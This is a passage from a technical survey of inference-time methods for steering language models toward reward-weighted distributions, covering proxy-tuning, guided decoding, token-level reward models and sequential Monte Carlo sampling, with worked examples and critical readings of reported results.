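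Results were less one-sided when the guides were tuned on film reviews, about 4,000 positive and 4,000 negative. On neutral prompts, 94.5% of continuations were positive with DExperts, compared with 50.0% for unguided GPT-2 and 52.7% for PPLM. On prompts that always led GPT-2 to a negative continuation, 36.4% were positive with DExperts and 43.8% with the positive expert alone, though the expert's text was less fluent. The base model's own tendencies can therefore weaken the guide's effect. All of these tests used models that only continue text, so they show little about whether a small model can get a large one to follow instructions.

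### Lending a small model's tuning to a large one

*Tuning Language Models by Proxy* (2024) tested that broader claim. Proxy-tuning takes a small model before and after tuning and adds the difference to a large untuned model:

softmax(z_large + z_small,tuned − z_small,untuned)

In "Tuning Language Models by Proxy", versions of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters steered the version with 70 billion. Across tests of knowledge, reasoning and safety, this closed 88% of the gap between the untuned 70-billion-parameter model and the chat version that Meta had tuned directly. The same method adapted models to code, question answering and mathematics, and updated GPT-3.5's knowledge of recent events without access to its weights.

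If the work per token grows in proportion to the number of parameters, the two small models add 20% to the computation, because they have 14 billion parameters in total and the large model has 70 billion. The developer tunes only a small model, and can reuse it with any larger model that has the same vocabulary.

Emulated fine-tuning (Mitchell and colleagues, 2024) uses essentially the same sum but treats the difference between the small models as a reward. The formula for the reward-weighted distribution shows why. Rearranged, it gives

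λ r(x, y) = log [ π_λ(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ] + log Z(x)

If tuning has brought the small model all the way to its target, the logarithm of its tuned probability over its untuned probability is therefore λ times the reward, apart from a constant for each prompt. Multiplying the large model's probability for a whole answer by the same ratio gives

π_large(y | x) · π_small,tuned(y | x) / π_small,untuned(y | x) ∝ π_large(y | x) · e^(λ r(x, y))

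which is the large model's own reward-weighted distribution. For whole answers, the argument does not require the two models to be alike.

The difficulty comes from applying the ratio one token at a time. This requires averages of e^(λ × reward), which are then taken over the small model's possible answers instead of the large model's. Suppose e^(λ × reward) is 3 for a correct answer and 1 for a wrong one, and a maths answer can start with a careful derivation or a quick estimate. The small model gets 20% of its derivations right and the large model gets 80% right, while both get half their estimates right.

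| Opening | Average for the small model | Average for the large model |
|---|---|---|
| Derivation | 1.4 | 2.6 |
| Estimate | 2.0 | 2.0 |

The right adjustment for the large model multiplies the odds of a derivation by 1.3, but the pair of small models multiplies them by 0.7, which steers the large model away from a method it is good at. Proxy-tuning and emulated fine-tuning both depend on the assumption that tuning changes a small model's next-token choices in much the same way as it would change the large model's. That assumption is more plausible for tone and refusals than for hard problems.

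Adding logits also requires the models to share a vocabulary, so that the logits being added are for the same token. The method needs the large model's logits too, and an interface like the one for GPT-3 Ada returns only the top few.

Weak-to-strong search (Zhou and colleagues, 2024) avoids both requirements by having the models exchange text. The large model writes several short candidate passages, which are ranked by the ratio of the probability the small tuned model gives them to the probability its untuned version does. In one typical setting, the program keeps four partial answers, extends each in four ways by five tokens, and keeps the best four of the sixteen. This is a form of block-by-block selection, which did better than choosing among finished answers in calculations by Verdun and colleagues. The ratio serves as a value function without any training on rewards, though it still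 predicts how well the small model would finish the answer.

### How well small models guide larger ones

Ding, Wang and colleagues (2025) formalize the assumption in *W2S-AlignTree* by supposing that the small model's probabilities for whole answers are proportional to the large model's raised to some power k, with the same k before and after tuning. The small pair's log ratio is then k times the large pair's plus a constant, so both rank all answers in the same order. The proof is correct, but the assumption is much too strong. If it held, raising the small model's probabilities to the power 1/k would recover the large model exactly, making the large model unnecessary. The ranking argument needs only the log ratios to correspond, and how closely they do is an empirical question.

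W2S-AlignTree searches a tree instead of keeping a fixed number of partial answers. The large model proposes continuations, a pair of small models scores them, and the program passes the best score in each branch back towards the root to decide where to search next. It explores more widely where the large model is uncertain, and at the end it ranks the complete answers again.

Ding and colleagues used a tuned and an untuned GPT-2, each with 124 million parameters, to guide a Llama 3 model with 8 billion. On a summarisation task, the tuned GPT-2 scored 0.12 on their reward model and the unguided Llama scored 1.57. With guidance, the Llama scored 1.89 using weak-to-strong search and 2.19 using W2S-AlignTree, so a model that writes poor summaries can still help to choose among better ones. On a positive film review task, the guided Llama scored 4.78, compared with 4.82 after direct training.

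Guiding models to follow general instructions was harder. When a pair of 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models served as the guide, weak-to-strong search scored below the unguided model for seven of eight large models on one reward model and four of eight on another. W2S-AlignTree scored below it for two of the eight on the first and one on the second. Weak-to-strong search did better with a pair of 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 models, scoring below the unguided model for three and two of the eight. Tuning had improved the Llama pair's own scores much more than the Qwen pair's, so the Qwen pair may have provided a weaker signal. All of these scores come from reward models, and Ding and colleagues ran weak-to-strong search as a baseline for their own method, W2S-AlignTree.

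Gan, Li and Luo (2026), in *To Intervene or Not*, examined when guidance from a small model fails. They studied nudging, a simpler technique in which the large model generates text alone until the probability of its most likely next token falls below a threshold, such as 40%, and a small tuned model then supplies the next token. They tried pairings among nine models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families on six benchmarks, and some pairings did worse than the large model alone. Qwen models guiding other Qwen models failed on every benchmark.

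Even where guidance helped, the amount varied. The following results come from 100 grade-school maths problems, with the last column calculated from the others:

| Large model | Small guide | Unguided | Guided | Trained directly | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 1.7B | 11% | 27% | 87% | 21% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 1B | 11% | 59% | 87% | 63% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Qwen3 1.7B | 32% | 54% | 86% | 41% |
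| Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.2 1B | 32% | 67% | 86% | 65% |

None of these is close to the 88% reported for proxy-tuning. The comparison is rough because nudging copies the guide's token, while proxy-tuning adds only the effect of tuning, and because the proxy-tuning figure covers several kinds of test. Still, an operator cannot assume that a small guide will recover most of the benefit of training.

Gan and colleagues found that pairings where the small guide model supplied more than about 20% of the tokens tended to do worse, significantly so on three of the six benchmarks. They suggest that the small model often does badly at the same points as the large one, and that its bad tokens then create more uncertainty and more interventions. The correlation alone cannot establish this, since a large model that is often uncertain would both need more help and score worse. Limiting interventions to 15%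 of tokens lowered accuracy in all four pairings they tried, which suggests that a high intervention rate is a symptom of a poor match. The overlap between the two models' vocabularies did not predict success.

Gan and colleagues' remedy, BlendIn, averages the two models' probabilities at uncertain points, giving more weight to the more confident model. The reported improvement of up to 50% is a rise from 0.10 to 0.15 on 100 prompts. On the full test sets, the gains were between zero and 0.02, and the confidence intervals overlapped heavily. The paper's more useful result is that the intervention rate can serve as a warning sign, because an operator can measure it on a small sample before relying on a pairing. Gan and colleagues conclude that inference-time methods cannot yet fully replace fine-tuning.

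### Amplifying a model's own tuning

If the small model limits the results, an operator who has already tuned the large model can use the large model's earlier version instead. *Alignment-Aware Decoding* (Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues, 2026) starts from the fact that the reward-weighted distribution keeps the reference model's tendencies. With λ = 1, an answer that earns one more point of reward than another is still less likely if the reference model produces it less than 37% as often. The method therefore chooses each token by how much tuning raised its probability.

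Suppose tuning changes the probabilities of four tokens from 60%, 15%, 20% and 0.1% to 50%, 30%, 19% and 1%, multiplying them by 0.83, 2, 0.95 and 10. The fourth token has the largest factor, but a change in such a rare token is probably noise. The method therefore considers only tokens at least a tenth as likely as the most likely one, which here means at least 5%. Of these, it picks the second token because it has the largest factor, while greedy decoding would pick the first. The method deliberately drops the KL penalty's pull towards the reference model, so it relies on this filter to keep the text sensible.

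Berdoz and colleagues tested the method mainly on models tuned with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on human comparisons without a separate reward model. On OLMo 2, a family of open models, an AI judge preferred the method's answers to the tuned model's greedy ones 71.5% of the time at 7 billion parameters and 75.2% at 13 billion.

Human raters were less decisive. In a study of 502 judgements on a smaller Llama model, they preferred the new method to greedy decoding from the tuned model 58.7% of the time. The judgements covered comparisons with four rival methods, so if they were split evenly, each comparison had at most about 125, and the result is hard to distinguish from chance. The raters also ranked best-of-2 last of the five methods, below the model before preference tuning, although a reward model had scored it above greedy decoding from the model both before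 and after tuning. This is a reason to be cautious about the many results in this field that rely only on reward scores.

In one experiment, smaller, separately tuned Llama models replaced the earlier version of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model as the guide. Subtracting a 3-billion-parameter model gave a reward score of 10.88 and subtracting a 1-billion-parameter one gave 13.08, both below the 13.64 of plain greedy decoding. Subtracting the model's own earlier version gave 19.27. The difference between two models of different sizes mixes the effects of size and tuning, which is also why proxy-tuning subtracts the untuned version of the same small model.

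Alignment-Aware Decoding still requires tuning the large model, and it also needs the checkpoint from before preference tuning, which developers do not always release. It runs two full-size models for every token, which halves the speed on a single GPU. Results were mixed for models trained with reinforcement learning against a reward model.

The method can also produce training data. Berdoz and colleagues ran DPO again with the method's answers as the preferred examples and ordinary samples as the rejected ones. Starting from a tenth of the human preference data, the retrained model came close to one trained on all of it. On two other datasets, one round of retraining helped, but a second made the results worse.

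## Guiding each token by the reward it is expected to lead to

An operator with a reward model can use it during generation to favour tokens that are likely to lead to a high-scoring answer. Best-of-16 with 500-token answers, by contrast, produces 8,000 tokens and discards 7,500 of them, including the later parts of answers that went wrong in their first sentence. The user also has to wait for all 16 answers, whereas a guided answer can appear as the model produces it. Guidance gives finer control than ordinary best-of-n, because the operator can set λ to any value.

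### The exact rule for the next token

The reward-weighted distribution fixes the probability of every complete answer, and these probabilities determine what the next token should be. Let s be the text so far. The chance that an answer starts with s is the sum of the probabilities of all answers that start with s. Under the reference model, each of them has the probability of s times the probability of the rest, so the sum comes to

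π_λ(s | x) = π_ref(s | x) · G(s) / Z(x)

Here G(s) is the average of e^(λ × reward) over the finished answers that the reference model would produce after s. The probability of a next token z is the chance that the answer starts with s followed by z, divided by the chance that it starts with s:

π_λ(z | x, s) = π_ref(z | x, s) · G(s, z) / G(s)

Exact guidance multiplies each token's probability by the average of e^(λ × reward) over its continuations, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. An operator who could do this at every step would draw exactly from the reward-weighted distribution while generating only one answer and discarding none.

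Many practical methods use a simpler rule based on V(s, z), the average reward of the same continuations:

π(z | x, s) ∝ π_ref(z | x, s) · e^(λ V(s, z))

The order of averaging and exponentiating changes the result. Suppose the reference model chooses token A 90% of the time and token B 10% of the time. Answers that start with A always earn a reward of 0.5, while those that start with B earn 1 or 0 with equal chance. With λ = 4, the exact rule multiplies A's probability by e², or 7.4, and B's by the average of e⁴ and 1, which is 27.8. B's share rises to 29%. The simpler rule uses the expected reward, which is 0.5 for both tokens, so B stays at 10%.

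| Reward weight λ | Probability of B, exact rule | Probability of B, expected-reward rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 10% |
| 2 | 15% | 10% |
| 4 | 29% | 10% |
| 8 | 75% | 10% |

The simpler rule undervalues B because V is the expected reward if the reference model finishes the answer unaided, but the guidance continues after B. If the next token decides between the two endings, either rule picks the good ending 98% of the time at λ = 4, so choosing B gives an expected reward of nearly 1, not 0.5. Over the whole answer, the average reward is 0.64 with the exact rule and 0.55 with the simpler rule. After subtracting the KL penalty, these fall to 0.56 and 0.53, compared with 0.50 for the unguided reference model.

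The simpler rule remains in use because V is much easier to estimate. Suppose that λ = 10 and that one continuation in a thousand earns a reward of 1 while the rest earn 0. The true value of G is about 23, almost all of it from the rare continuation. A sample of a thousand continuations has a 37% chance of missing the rare one, in which case the estimate of G is 1. The same sample gives an estimate of 0 for V, only 0.001 below its true value.

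### Controlled Decoding

Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2024) built their method in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* on the expected-reward rule. They show that the rule exactly solves a token-by-token objective, which rewards the expected gain in V and penalises the KL divergence of each token's probabilities. They acknowledge that this objective is more restrictive than the whole-answer one.

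The main component is a prefix scorer, a separate model that estimates V for any unfinished answer. Mudgal and colleagues trained it in two ways. For CD-FUDGE, they sampled answers from the reference model, scored each finished answer with the reward model, and used that score as the training target for every prefix. A single answer's score is a noisy estimate of the average, but the prediction with the smallest squared error is the average. They prove that this procedure, which follows FUDGE, converges towards the right values if the training answers come from the reference model.

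The other version, CD-Q, uses the fact that the value of a text is the average value of the texts one token longer, weighted by the reference model's probabilities. If the reference model gives two possible next tokens probabilities of 60% and 40%, and the scorer currently estimates their values at 0.2 and 0.7, the target for the text so far is 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.40. For a finished answer the target is its actual reward, and repeated training carries this information back towards the beginning of the answer. CD-Q can learn from answers that another model wrote, though it still needs the reference model's next-token probabilities.

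The operator can add λ times the estimated value to each token's logit, which takes one run of the scorer per token. Alternatively, the operator can select a block of M tokens at a time. The reference model writes K different continuations of that length, the operator keeps the one with the highest prefix score, and the process repeats until the answer ends.

Selecting in blocks moves the model further from its original distribution than best-of-n does, for about the same amount of generation. Each block can add as much KL divergence as best-of-K does over a whole answer. With K = 6 the limit is 0.96 nats per block, so three blocks can add up to 2.88 nats, close to the limit of 2.93 for best-of-50.

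Mudgal and colleagues tested this on the smallest version of Google's PaLM 2. They compared it with best-of-n and with three training methods: PPO, the standard reinforcement-learning algorithm for human feedback; DPO; and IPO, a variant of DPO with extra regularisation. They judged each method by how well it did at a given KL divergence.

| Goal | Block-by-block CD-Q against training | Block-by-block CD-Q against best-of-n |
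|---|---|---|
| Longer replies | Better than PPO, DPO and IPO | Equal, with 6 candidates instead of 50 |
| Helpful and harmless dialogue | Better than PPO and IPO | Worse |
| Better summaries | Better than IPO | Worse |

The match with best-of-50 holds only for length, which can be measured exactly but hardly resembles what people want from a chatbot. On dialogue, where a larger PaLM 2 model acted as judge, token-by-token guidance barely improved on the other methods. The prefix scorers may have been too weak. Their accuracy at identifying which of two finished answers people had preferred was about 63%, compared with 71% for the reward model.

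The comparison with training is fairly strong within its range because two of the researchers' choices favour training. They measured KL divergence over whole answers, which PPO, DPO and IPO optimise directly and Controlled Decoding does not, and they used upper bounds on the divergence of best-of-n and block selection. However, they considered only divergences below 10 nats and used a very small model, so the result doesn't show what training can achieve at larger divergences.

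Blocks that were too short made the trade-off worse on dialogue. The simplified theory of Verdun and colleagues would suggest the opposite, but it assumes an accurate reward after every token. Mudgal and colleagues did not test blocks longer than 32 tokens because the savings over best-of-n would disappear.

An operator can reuse the prefix scorer on other models without retraining it. The scorer for the smallest PaLM 2 worked on two larger versions, one for length and one for dialogue, and did about as well as best-of-n both times. Block selection also worked well with a DPO-trained model, where it needed 8 candidates to reach about the same result at 5 nats as it did with 32 candidates without DPO.

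### Scoring fragments with an ordinary reward model

Khanov, Burapacheep and Li (2024), in *ARGS*, avoid training a prefix scorer. At each step, their method takes the k most probable next tokens, attaches each one to the text so far, and has an ordinary reward model score the resulting fragment. It then ranks the tokens by

log π_ref(v | s) + w · r(s, v)

where v is the candidate token and w sets the strength of the reward. If two tokens have probabilities of 60% and 30%, the logarithms differ by 0.69. With w = 1.5, the less likely token wins if its fragment scores at least 0.46 points higher. The operator can take the top token or sample among the k candidates.

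With k = 10, a 128-token answer requires 1,280 reward scores, compared with ten for best-of-10. Storing earlier calculations reduces the computation needed for each score. Deng and Raffel's Reward-Augmented Decoding (2023) can do this because its reward model is unidirectional, meaning it processes text from left to right.

Khanov and colleagues tested ARGS on a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model that they had fine-tuned on preferred answers. It raised the average reward by 19.56% over greedy decoding, but the same reward model both guided and scored the answers. GPT-4, a more independent judge, rated the ARGS answer at least as good in 64.33% of cases. That figure includes ties, so two equally good methods could score above 50%. As w increased, the average reward rose and then fell, which Khanov and colleagues attribute to the pursuit of short-term reward.

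Critics object that the reward model was trained on complete answers, so it has no sound basis for scoring partial ones. The fragment "To put out a grease fire, pour water" looks like dangerous advice, but the sentence might continue "on it and you will spread the flames". The exact rule would average the reward over possible endings, whereas ARGS scores the fragment itself. *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* (2024) identifies scoring fragments this way as a cause of inadequate rewards during generation.

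A learned value function is designed to avoid this problem, but it can fail too. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*, ran ARGS and a token-by-token form of Controlled Decoding on two newer models. The prompts came from HH-RLHF, a dataset of conversations rated for helpfulness and harmlessness, and from SHP, a dataset of questions and answers from Reddit. The average rewards were as follows:

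| Model and prompts | Unguided | Controlled Decoding | ARGS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B, HH-RLHF | 2.76 | 3.09 | 3.23 |
| Qwen3 8B, SHP | 2.95 | 3.10 | 3.26 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct, HH-RLHF | −0.24 | No meaningful gain | 1.87 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct, SHP | 1.62 | No meaningful gain | 2.97 |

The two models had different reward models, so their scores are not comparable. Wang, Lin and colleagues had trained the value function on Llama's own answers, ten for each of 10,000 prompts, so the failure on Llama was not a failure to transfer between models. With one reward model, performance fell quickly as they increased the guidance, and with another, the best setting gained only 0.06. More training data, other learning rates and other designs for the value function did not help.

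They suggest that Llama's answers to the training prompts may have differed too much from its answers to the test prompts, but they did not establish this. ARGS has no value function that could fail in this way. Their results cover only token-by-token guidance, which also did little for dialogue in the tests by Mudgal and colleagues, so they do not show whether block selection would have worked. Still, an operator who trains a prefix scorer for a new model needs to check that it helps.

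### Reward models that score tokens

Another reply is to train the reward model on partial answers instead of complete ones, as *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* proposes. The paper reports better results than ARGS and Controlled Decoding, but its method does not recover the shared objective. It proves that the resulting token probabilities are a ratio of two different reward-weighted policies, and that finding token probabilities equivalent to a single such policy is intractable, which is another form of the difficulty of computing G.

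*Efficient Inference-time Control and Alignment*, a University of Waterloo thesis, also concludes that stable guidance needs carefully designed token-level reward models. It proposes two such models and an algorithm that adds little overhead during generation. The thesis supervisor, Pascal Poupart, co-wrote the earlier paper, so the thesis is not independent support.

*GenARM* (2024) uses what it calls an autoregressive reward model. Its architecture is that of an ordinary language model, and it gives a probability p(z | x, s) to every possible next token. *PARM* (2025) sets out the definition, in which an answer's reward is the sum of the logarithms of its tokens' probabilities:

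r(x, y) = log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + …

Developers train this reward model on pairs of answers with a label for the better one. To guide a frozen language model, the operator multiplies each of its next-token probabilities by p(z | x, s)^λ, where p(z | x, s) is the reward model's probability for that token, and rescales the products to sum to 1. Suppose the language model gives two tokens probabilities of 70% and 30%, and the reward model gives them 40% and 60%. With λ = 1, the products are 0.28 and 0.18, which rescale to 61% and 39%. With λ = 2, the result is 51% and 49%.

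One run of the reward model scores the whole vocabulary, while ARGS has to score each candidate separately. The training signal also reaches every token, so there is no need to treat a partial answer as a finished one. Later systems for combining several preferences, such as *PARM* and *UniARM* (2026), keep the same definition of reward.

GenARM's token rule still only approximates the reward-weighted distribution. When the reward is a sum over tokens, G(s, z) contains one factor for z and another for its possible continuations. The rule uses only the factor for z, so it is exact only when the other factor is the same for every candidate token. Otherwise, it gives too much weight to tokens that have a high reward themselves but lead to poor continuations.

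### Choosing sentences instead of tokens

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Alignment for Large Language Models via Textual Model Predictive Control*, argue that guiding individual tokens is itself the problem. In a long answer, it is hard to tell which early token deserves credit for the final reward, a difficulty they call the "curse of horizon". Repeatedly rewriting the whole answer is also difficult because there are too many possible rewrites to search.

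Their compromise borrows from model predictive control, an engineering technique in which a controller plans several steps ahead, carries out part of the plan and plans again. The model first writes several complete answers. The program scores their parts, such as the sentences of a translation or the bug fixes in a piece of code, and stores those that score above a threshold. It then repeatedly has the model write new answers that build on the stored parts, replacing weaker parts as better ones appear. The method requires no new training because the frozen model supplies all the candidates.

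Wang and colleagues tested it with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on translation of long passages, long chat responses and programming, and reported improvements on all three. The method suits translation and programming because a translated sentence or a test result can be scored fairly clearly on its own. In open-ended conversation, parts of an answer are harder to score, so some of the trouble with fragments returns.

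The method in *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* also works on segments, but it starts a new one wherever the model is uncertain about the next token. At each step it computes the entropy of the next-token probabilities, which is high when many tokens are plausible. The usual threshold, 1.5 nats, is the entropy of an even choice among about 4.5 tokens. When the entropy exceeds the threshold, the method uses the gradient of the reward model's score to estimate which token would raise the score most, and inserts that token. The model then continues until the next uncertain position. The method tries several inserted tokens for each segment and keeps the version with the highest reward.

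Critics of selection say it can only find answers the model already tends to produce. Guiding each token by its expected reward responds to this criticism, because it can steer the text toward answers that ordinary sampling would rarely reach. Lin and Zhang compared the method with ARGS and best-of-64 on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The safety test used harmful requests for which the attacker had already written the opening of a compliant answer. MMLU-Pro is a demanding set of multiple-choice questions.

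| Method | Successful attacks | Accuracy on MMLU-Pro | Minutes for 100 MMLU-Pro questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unguided | 54.0% | 44.1% | Not reported |
| ARGS | 43.1% | 51.4% | 1,455 |
| Best-of-64 | 34.3% | 52.5% | 1,293 |
| Gradient-guided | 26.2% | 54.0% | 367 |

On short chat answers, the gradient-guided method took 252 minutes, compared with 212 for ARGS and 201 for best-of-64. It refused 3.6% of harmless requests, more than best-of-64 (0.4%) but fewer than the unguided model (6.0%).

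In an ablation, Lin and Zhang removed the gradient and sampled the segments from the model instead. Accuracy on MMLU-Pro fell only from 54.0% to 52.9%, so selecting among segments accounts for most of the improvement in question answering. The attack success rate rose from 26.0% to 38.0%, so the gradient matters mainly when the model's own continuations are likely to be bad.

The advantage was smaller with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and a weaker reward model. Attacks succeeded 59.4% of the time with gradient guidance, compared with 67.8% without guidance. ARGS lowered accuracy on MMLU-Pro from 39.5% to 37.3%. Guiding segments instead of tokens therefore still depends on a good reward model.

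### Rewriting an answer and scoring it whole

Energy-based decoding scores only complete answers. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) designed it in *The Missing Piece in Pre-trained Model Evaluation* for base models, which often continue a question as if it were a passage of text instead of answering it. The base model first writes four answers, and the program starts from the one with the highest reward. It then cuts this answer at a random point, has the model write a new ending, and scores the result. After twelve such attempts, it returns the current answer.

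The program always accepts a new ending that scores at least as well as the old one. It accepts a worse one with probability e^(λ × change in score), after dividing scores by the standard deviation of the first four. With λ set to 3.5, an answer half a standard deviation worse has a 17% chance of acceptance, and one a full standard deviation worse has a 3% chance. This rule, known as Metropolis–Hastings, would eventually sample from the reward-weighted distribution if the program ran for long enough, but twelve steps do not guarantee getting close to it. The reference model's probabilities do not appear in the rule because the model wrote the new ending, so likely endings already come up more often.

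Qwen3-8B-Base gained the most. Its score on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of following instructions, rose from 8.8 to 44.5. Llama 3 8B's score rose only from 1.5 to 3.9, and its accuracy on 500 maths problems rose only from 1.6% to 4.2%. A small reward model was often sufficient. On the same maths problems, Qwen2.5-7B scored 72.0% with a 0.6-billion-parameter reward model and 72.2% with an 8-billion-parameter one.

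The method is slow, taking 415 seconds for an average open-ended question on Qwen3-8B-Base, compared with 21 for direct sampling. The researchers compared it only with direct sampling and power sampling, which sharpens the model's own distribution without a reward model. Best-of-n with the same reward model would be a fairer test. The method generates four complete answers and twelve new endings of about half an answer each, or roughly ten answers' worth of text, so best-of-10 would be the natural comparison. That comparison is more important because the method performed best with 25 candidates, the largest number the researchers tried.

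## Sampling from the reward-weighted distribution

Best-of-n and most guided decoding methods search for answers that score well. Other researchers instead try to sample from the reward-weighted distribution as accurately as they can. Their main argument is that running such a sampler for longer brings the output closer to a target that the operator fixed in advance by choosing λ, whereas drawing more candidates in best-of-n pushes the output towards higher scores and further from the reference model.

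### Alignment as probabilistic inference

Korbak and colleagues interpret the formula for the reward-weighted distribution as Bayes' rule. The reference model supplies the prior, which is the probability of each answer before any evidence about its quality. Faria and Smith (2025), in *Sample, Don't Search*, describe the evidence as a person's approval. If the chance that a person approves of an answer is proportional to e^(λ × reward), then

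P(answer | approved) ∝ π_ref(answer) · e^(λ r(answer))

which is the reward-weighted distribution. An operator with the model's probabilities can compute the right-hand side for any single answer, and only the constant Z(x) is missing. Statisticians have long had methods for drawing samples from a distribution without knowing its constant.

Maximising reward is a different task because it does not use the prior. Suppose the only requirement is that a chatbot never swears. The Bayesian target removes every answer with a swear word and keeps the relative probabilities of the rest. Under pure reward maximisation, all clean answers score the same, so a model that always gives the same polite sentence is optimal. Korbak and colleagues add that some training methods that minimise a divergence but are not reinforcement learning work about as well as the usual recipe, whereas reinforcement learning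 without the penalty does not. They conclude that the usual recipe works because it matches a target distribution, not because it maximises reward.

Searching for a single best answer can also go wrong even when no reward model is involved. Lew, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2023), in *Sequential Monte Carlo Steering of Large Language Models using Probabilistic Programs*, asked a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model to continue "The Fed says". A wide beam search returned the one word "no". The model gives that reply a probability of about 1 in 125,000, so sampling would almost never produce it. Beam search chose it because each longer reply is even less likely, since the remaining probability is spread over a huge number of them.

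Faria and Smith show that if scores follow a bell curve, best-of-n roughly matches a reward-weighted distribution whose λ grows with n. For scores with a standard deviation of 1, their formula gives a λ of about 1.6 for 16 draws and 3.1 for 1,024. The derivation relies on strong assumptions, but it explains why more draws can do harm when the reward model is imperfect.

Korbak and colleagues concede that the Bayesian view offers little guidance on settings such as λ. It also does not explain why reward rises roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence during training. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that an explicit KL penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping training at a chosen divergence. It cites a finding that the penalty yields more proxy reward at the same divergence but no more true reward. The value of sampling faithfully from the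 target distribution therefore depends on the reward that defines it.

### Sequential Monte Carlo

The simplest sampler for the target distribution is soft best-of-n, which weights finished answers by e^(λ × reward). Statisticians call this importance sampling. Its weakness is that the weights arrive only after the model has finished writing. Sequential Monte Carlo applies weights along the way, using a set of partial answers called particles:

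1. The model extends each particle by a token or a short passage.
2. The program gives each particle a weight for how promising the extension has made it.
3. The program draws a new set of the same size from the old one, in proportion to the weights. It may copy a promising particle several times and drop a poor one.
4. The copies start again with equal weights, and the cycle repeats until every answer is complete.

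Suppose four particles have weights of 0.1, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 after an extension. Drawing four replacements gives the following results:

| Particle | Weight | Expected copies | Chance of disappearing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.4 | 66% |
| B | 0.1 | 0.4 | 66% |
| C | 0.3 | 1.2 | 24% |
| D | 0.5 | 2.0 | 6% |

The effective sample size measures how many equally weighted particles the weighted set is equivalent to. It is 1 divided by the sum of the squared weights, here 1/(0.01 + 0.01 + 0.09 + 0.25), or about 2.8. Equal weights would give 4, and a single particle with all the weight would give 1. Resampling adds randomness, so a common rule is to resample only when the effective sample size falls below half the number of particles. Here 2.8 is above the threshold of 2, so the program would keep all four particles and carry their weights forward.

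Lew and colleagues used the method to enforce rules that a token-by-token filter handles badly, such as continuing "The Fed says" with no word longer than five letters. Blocking each token that breaks the rule let the model write "mortg", which fits the limit but can't be completed sensibly within it. Their sampler weights each particle by the total probability the model gives to legal next tokens. If legal tokens hold 90% of the probability after one particle and 0.1% after another, the second is 900 times less likely to be kept in resampling. The sampler produced a fluent sentence about the Fed buying debt.

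To keep copies of one particle from dominating the sample, Lew and colleagues extend every particle in several ways and resample without replacement, so no extension can be selected twice. They also cache the model's calculations for shared prefixes, which brings the total computation close to that of beam search. Their paper is a workshop abstract with preliminary demonstrations, so it shows what the method can express more than how well it performs.

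### Twist functions

A rule about word length gives information at every token, but a reward model scores only the finished answer. The program therefore needs an estimate of how a partial answer will turn out. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, train a twist function, ψ, for this purpose. The ideal twist is proportional to G, the average of e^(λ × reward) over possible endings, which also appears in the exact rule for the next token. When the reference model proposes the next token z after text s, the particle's weight is

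ψ(s, z) / ψ(s)

At the last token, the program replaces the ψ in the numerator with the true e^(λ × reward). Suppose a particle's twist goes from 1 to 2 to 6, and the finished answer has an e^(λ × reward) of 3. The particle's weights are 2, 3 and 0.5, and their product is 3, the correct total. The method therefore approaches the same target distribution as the number of particles grows, even if the twist is inaccurate. With few particles, an inaccurate twist does harm because the program may drop an answer that would have earned a high reward.

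Zhao and colleagues also use the twist ψ to choose tokens. They multiply each token's probability by its ψ value and rescale the results to sum to one. This is guided decoding, with resampling to correct its errors.

Zhao and colleagues train the twist ψ by contrasting examples from the target distribution with examples from the distribution that the current twist implies. Training raises ψ on openings from the first set and lowers it on openings from the second, until both sets contain the same openings equally often. Every finished answer provides an example at each length. When exact target samples are unavailable, they approximate them by drawing answers with the current twist and reweighting them by their true reward. They chose a training objective that heavily penalises failing to cover openings that the target contains, because a particle dropped early cannot return.

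The operator can also bound the method's error. The product of the average weights from each step is an unbiased estimate of Z. The logarithm of this estimate is too low on average, which gives a lower bound on log Z. If the operator has one exact sample from the target, forcing it to survive every resampling step gives an upper bound. The gap between the bounds limits the sum of the KL divergences in both directions between the distribution of the method's answers and the target. If the bounds are −8.2 and −8.0, that sum is at most 0.2 nats.

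Exact samples are easy to get in some tasks. To test filling in the text before a given ending, Zhao and colleagues let the model write 25 tokens and treated the last ten as the ending. The first 15 are then an exact sample of text that leads to it. There is usually no such shortcut for a chatbot's reward model, so the operator can compute the lower bound but not the gap.

One test targeted children's stories that a classifier rated more than 99% likely to be toxic, because finding rare bad outputs helps developers test a model. Sampling from the reference model and discarding failures could take hundreds of thousands of stories per success. Sequential Monte Carlo eventually gave nearly exact samples when the reference model proposed the tokens. Using the twist to propose tokens required orders of magnitude fewer particles, and resampling then made no visible difference.

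Zhao and colleagues also compared twist-guided sampling, without resampling, against models trained towards the same target. PPO is the reinforcement-learning algorithm described earlier, and distributional policy gradient (DPG) trains a model to cover everything in the target. In each cell, the first figure is the KL divergence of the method from the target and the second is the divergence of the target from the method, both in nats.

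| Method | Toxic stories | One-star reviews | Filling a gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twist, trained by contrast | 1.11 / 1.07 | 0.55 / 0.47 | 23.9 / 8.9 |
| Twist, trained as in FUDGE | 3.24 / 2.00 | 1.01 / 0.77 | 60.9 / 19.9 |
| Model trained with PPO | 0.98 / 1.32 | 1.04 / 0.87 | 19.4 / 14.1 |
| Model trained with DPG | 1.09 / 1.12 | 0.72 / 0.57 | 13.3 / 4.9 |

The contrastive twist was best on reviews and competitive on stories, while DPG was clearly best at filling gaps. The experiments used GPT-2 Medium and a 33-million-parameter story model, so they provide little evidence about large chatbots.

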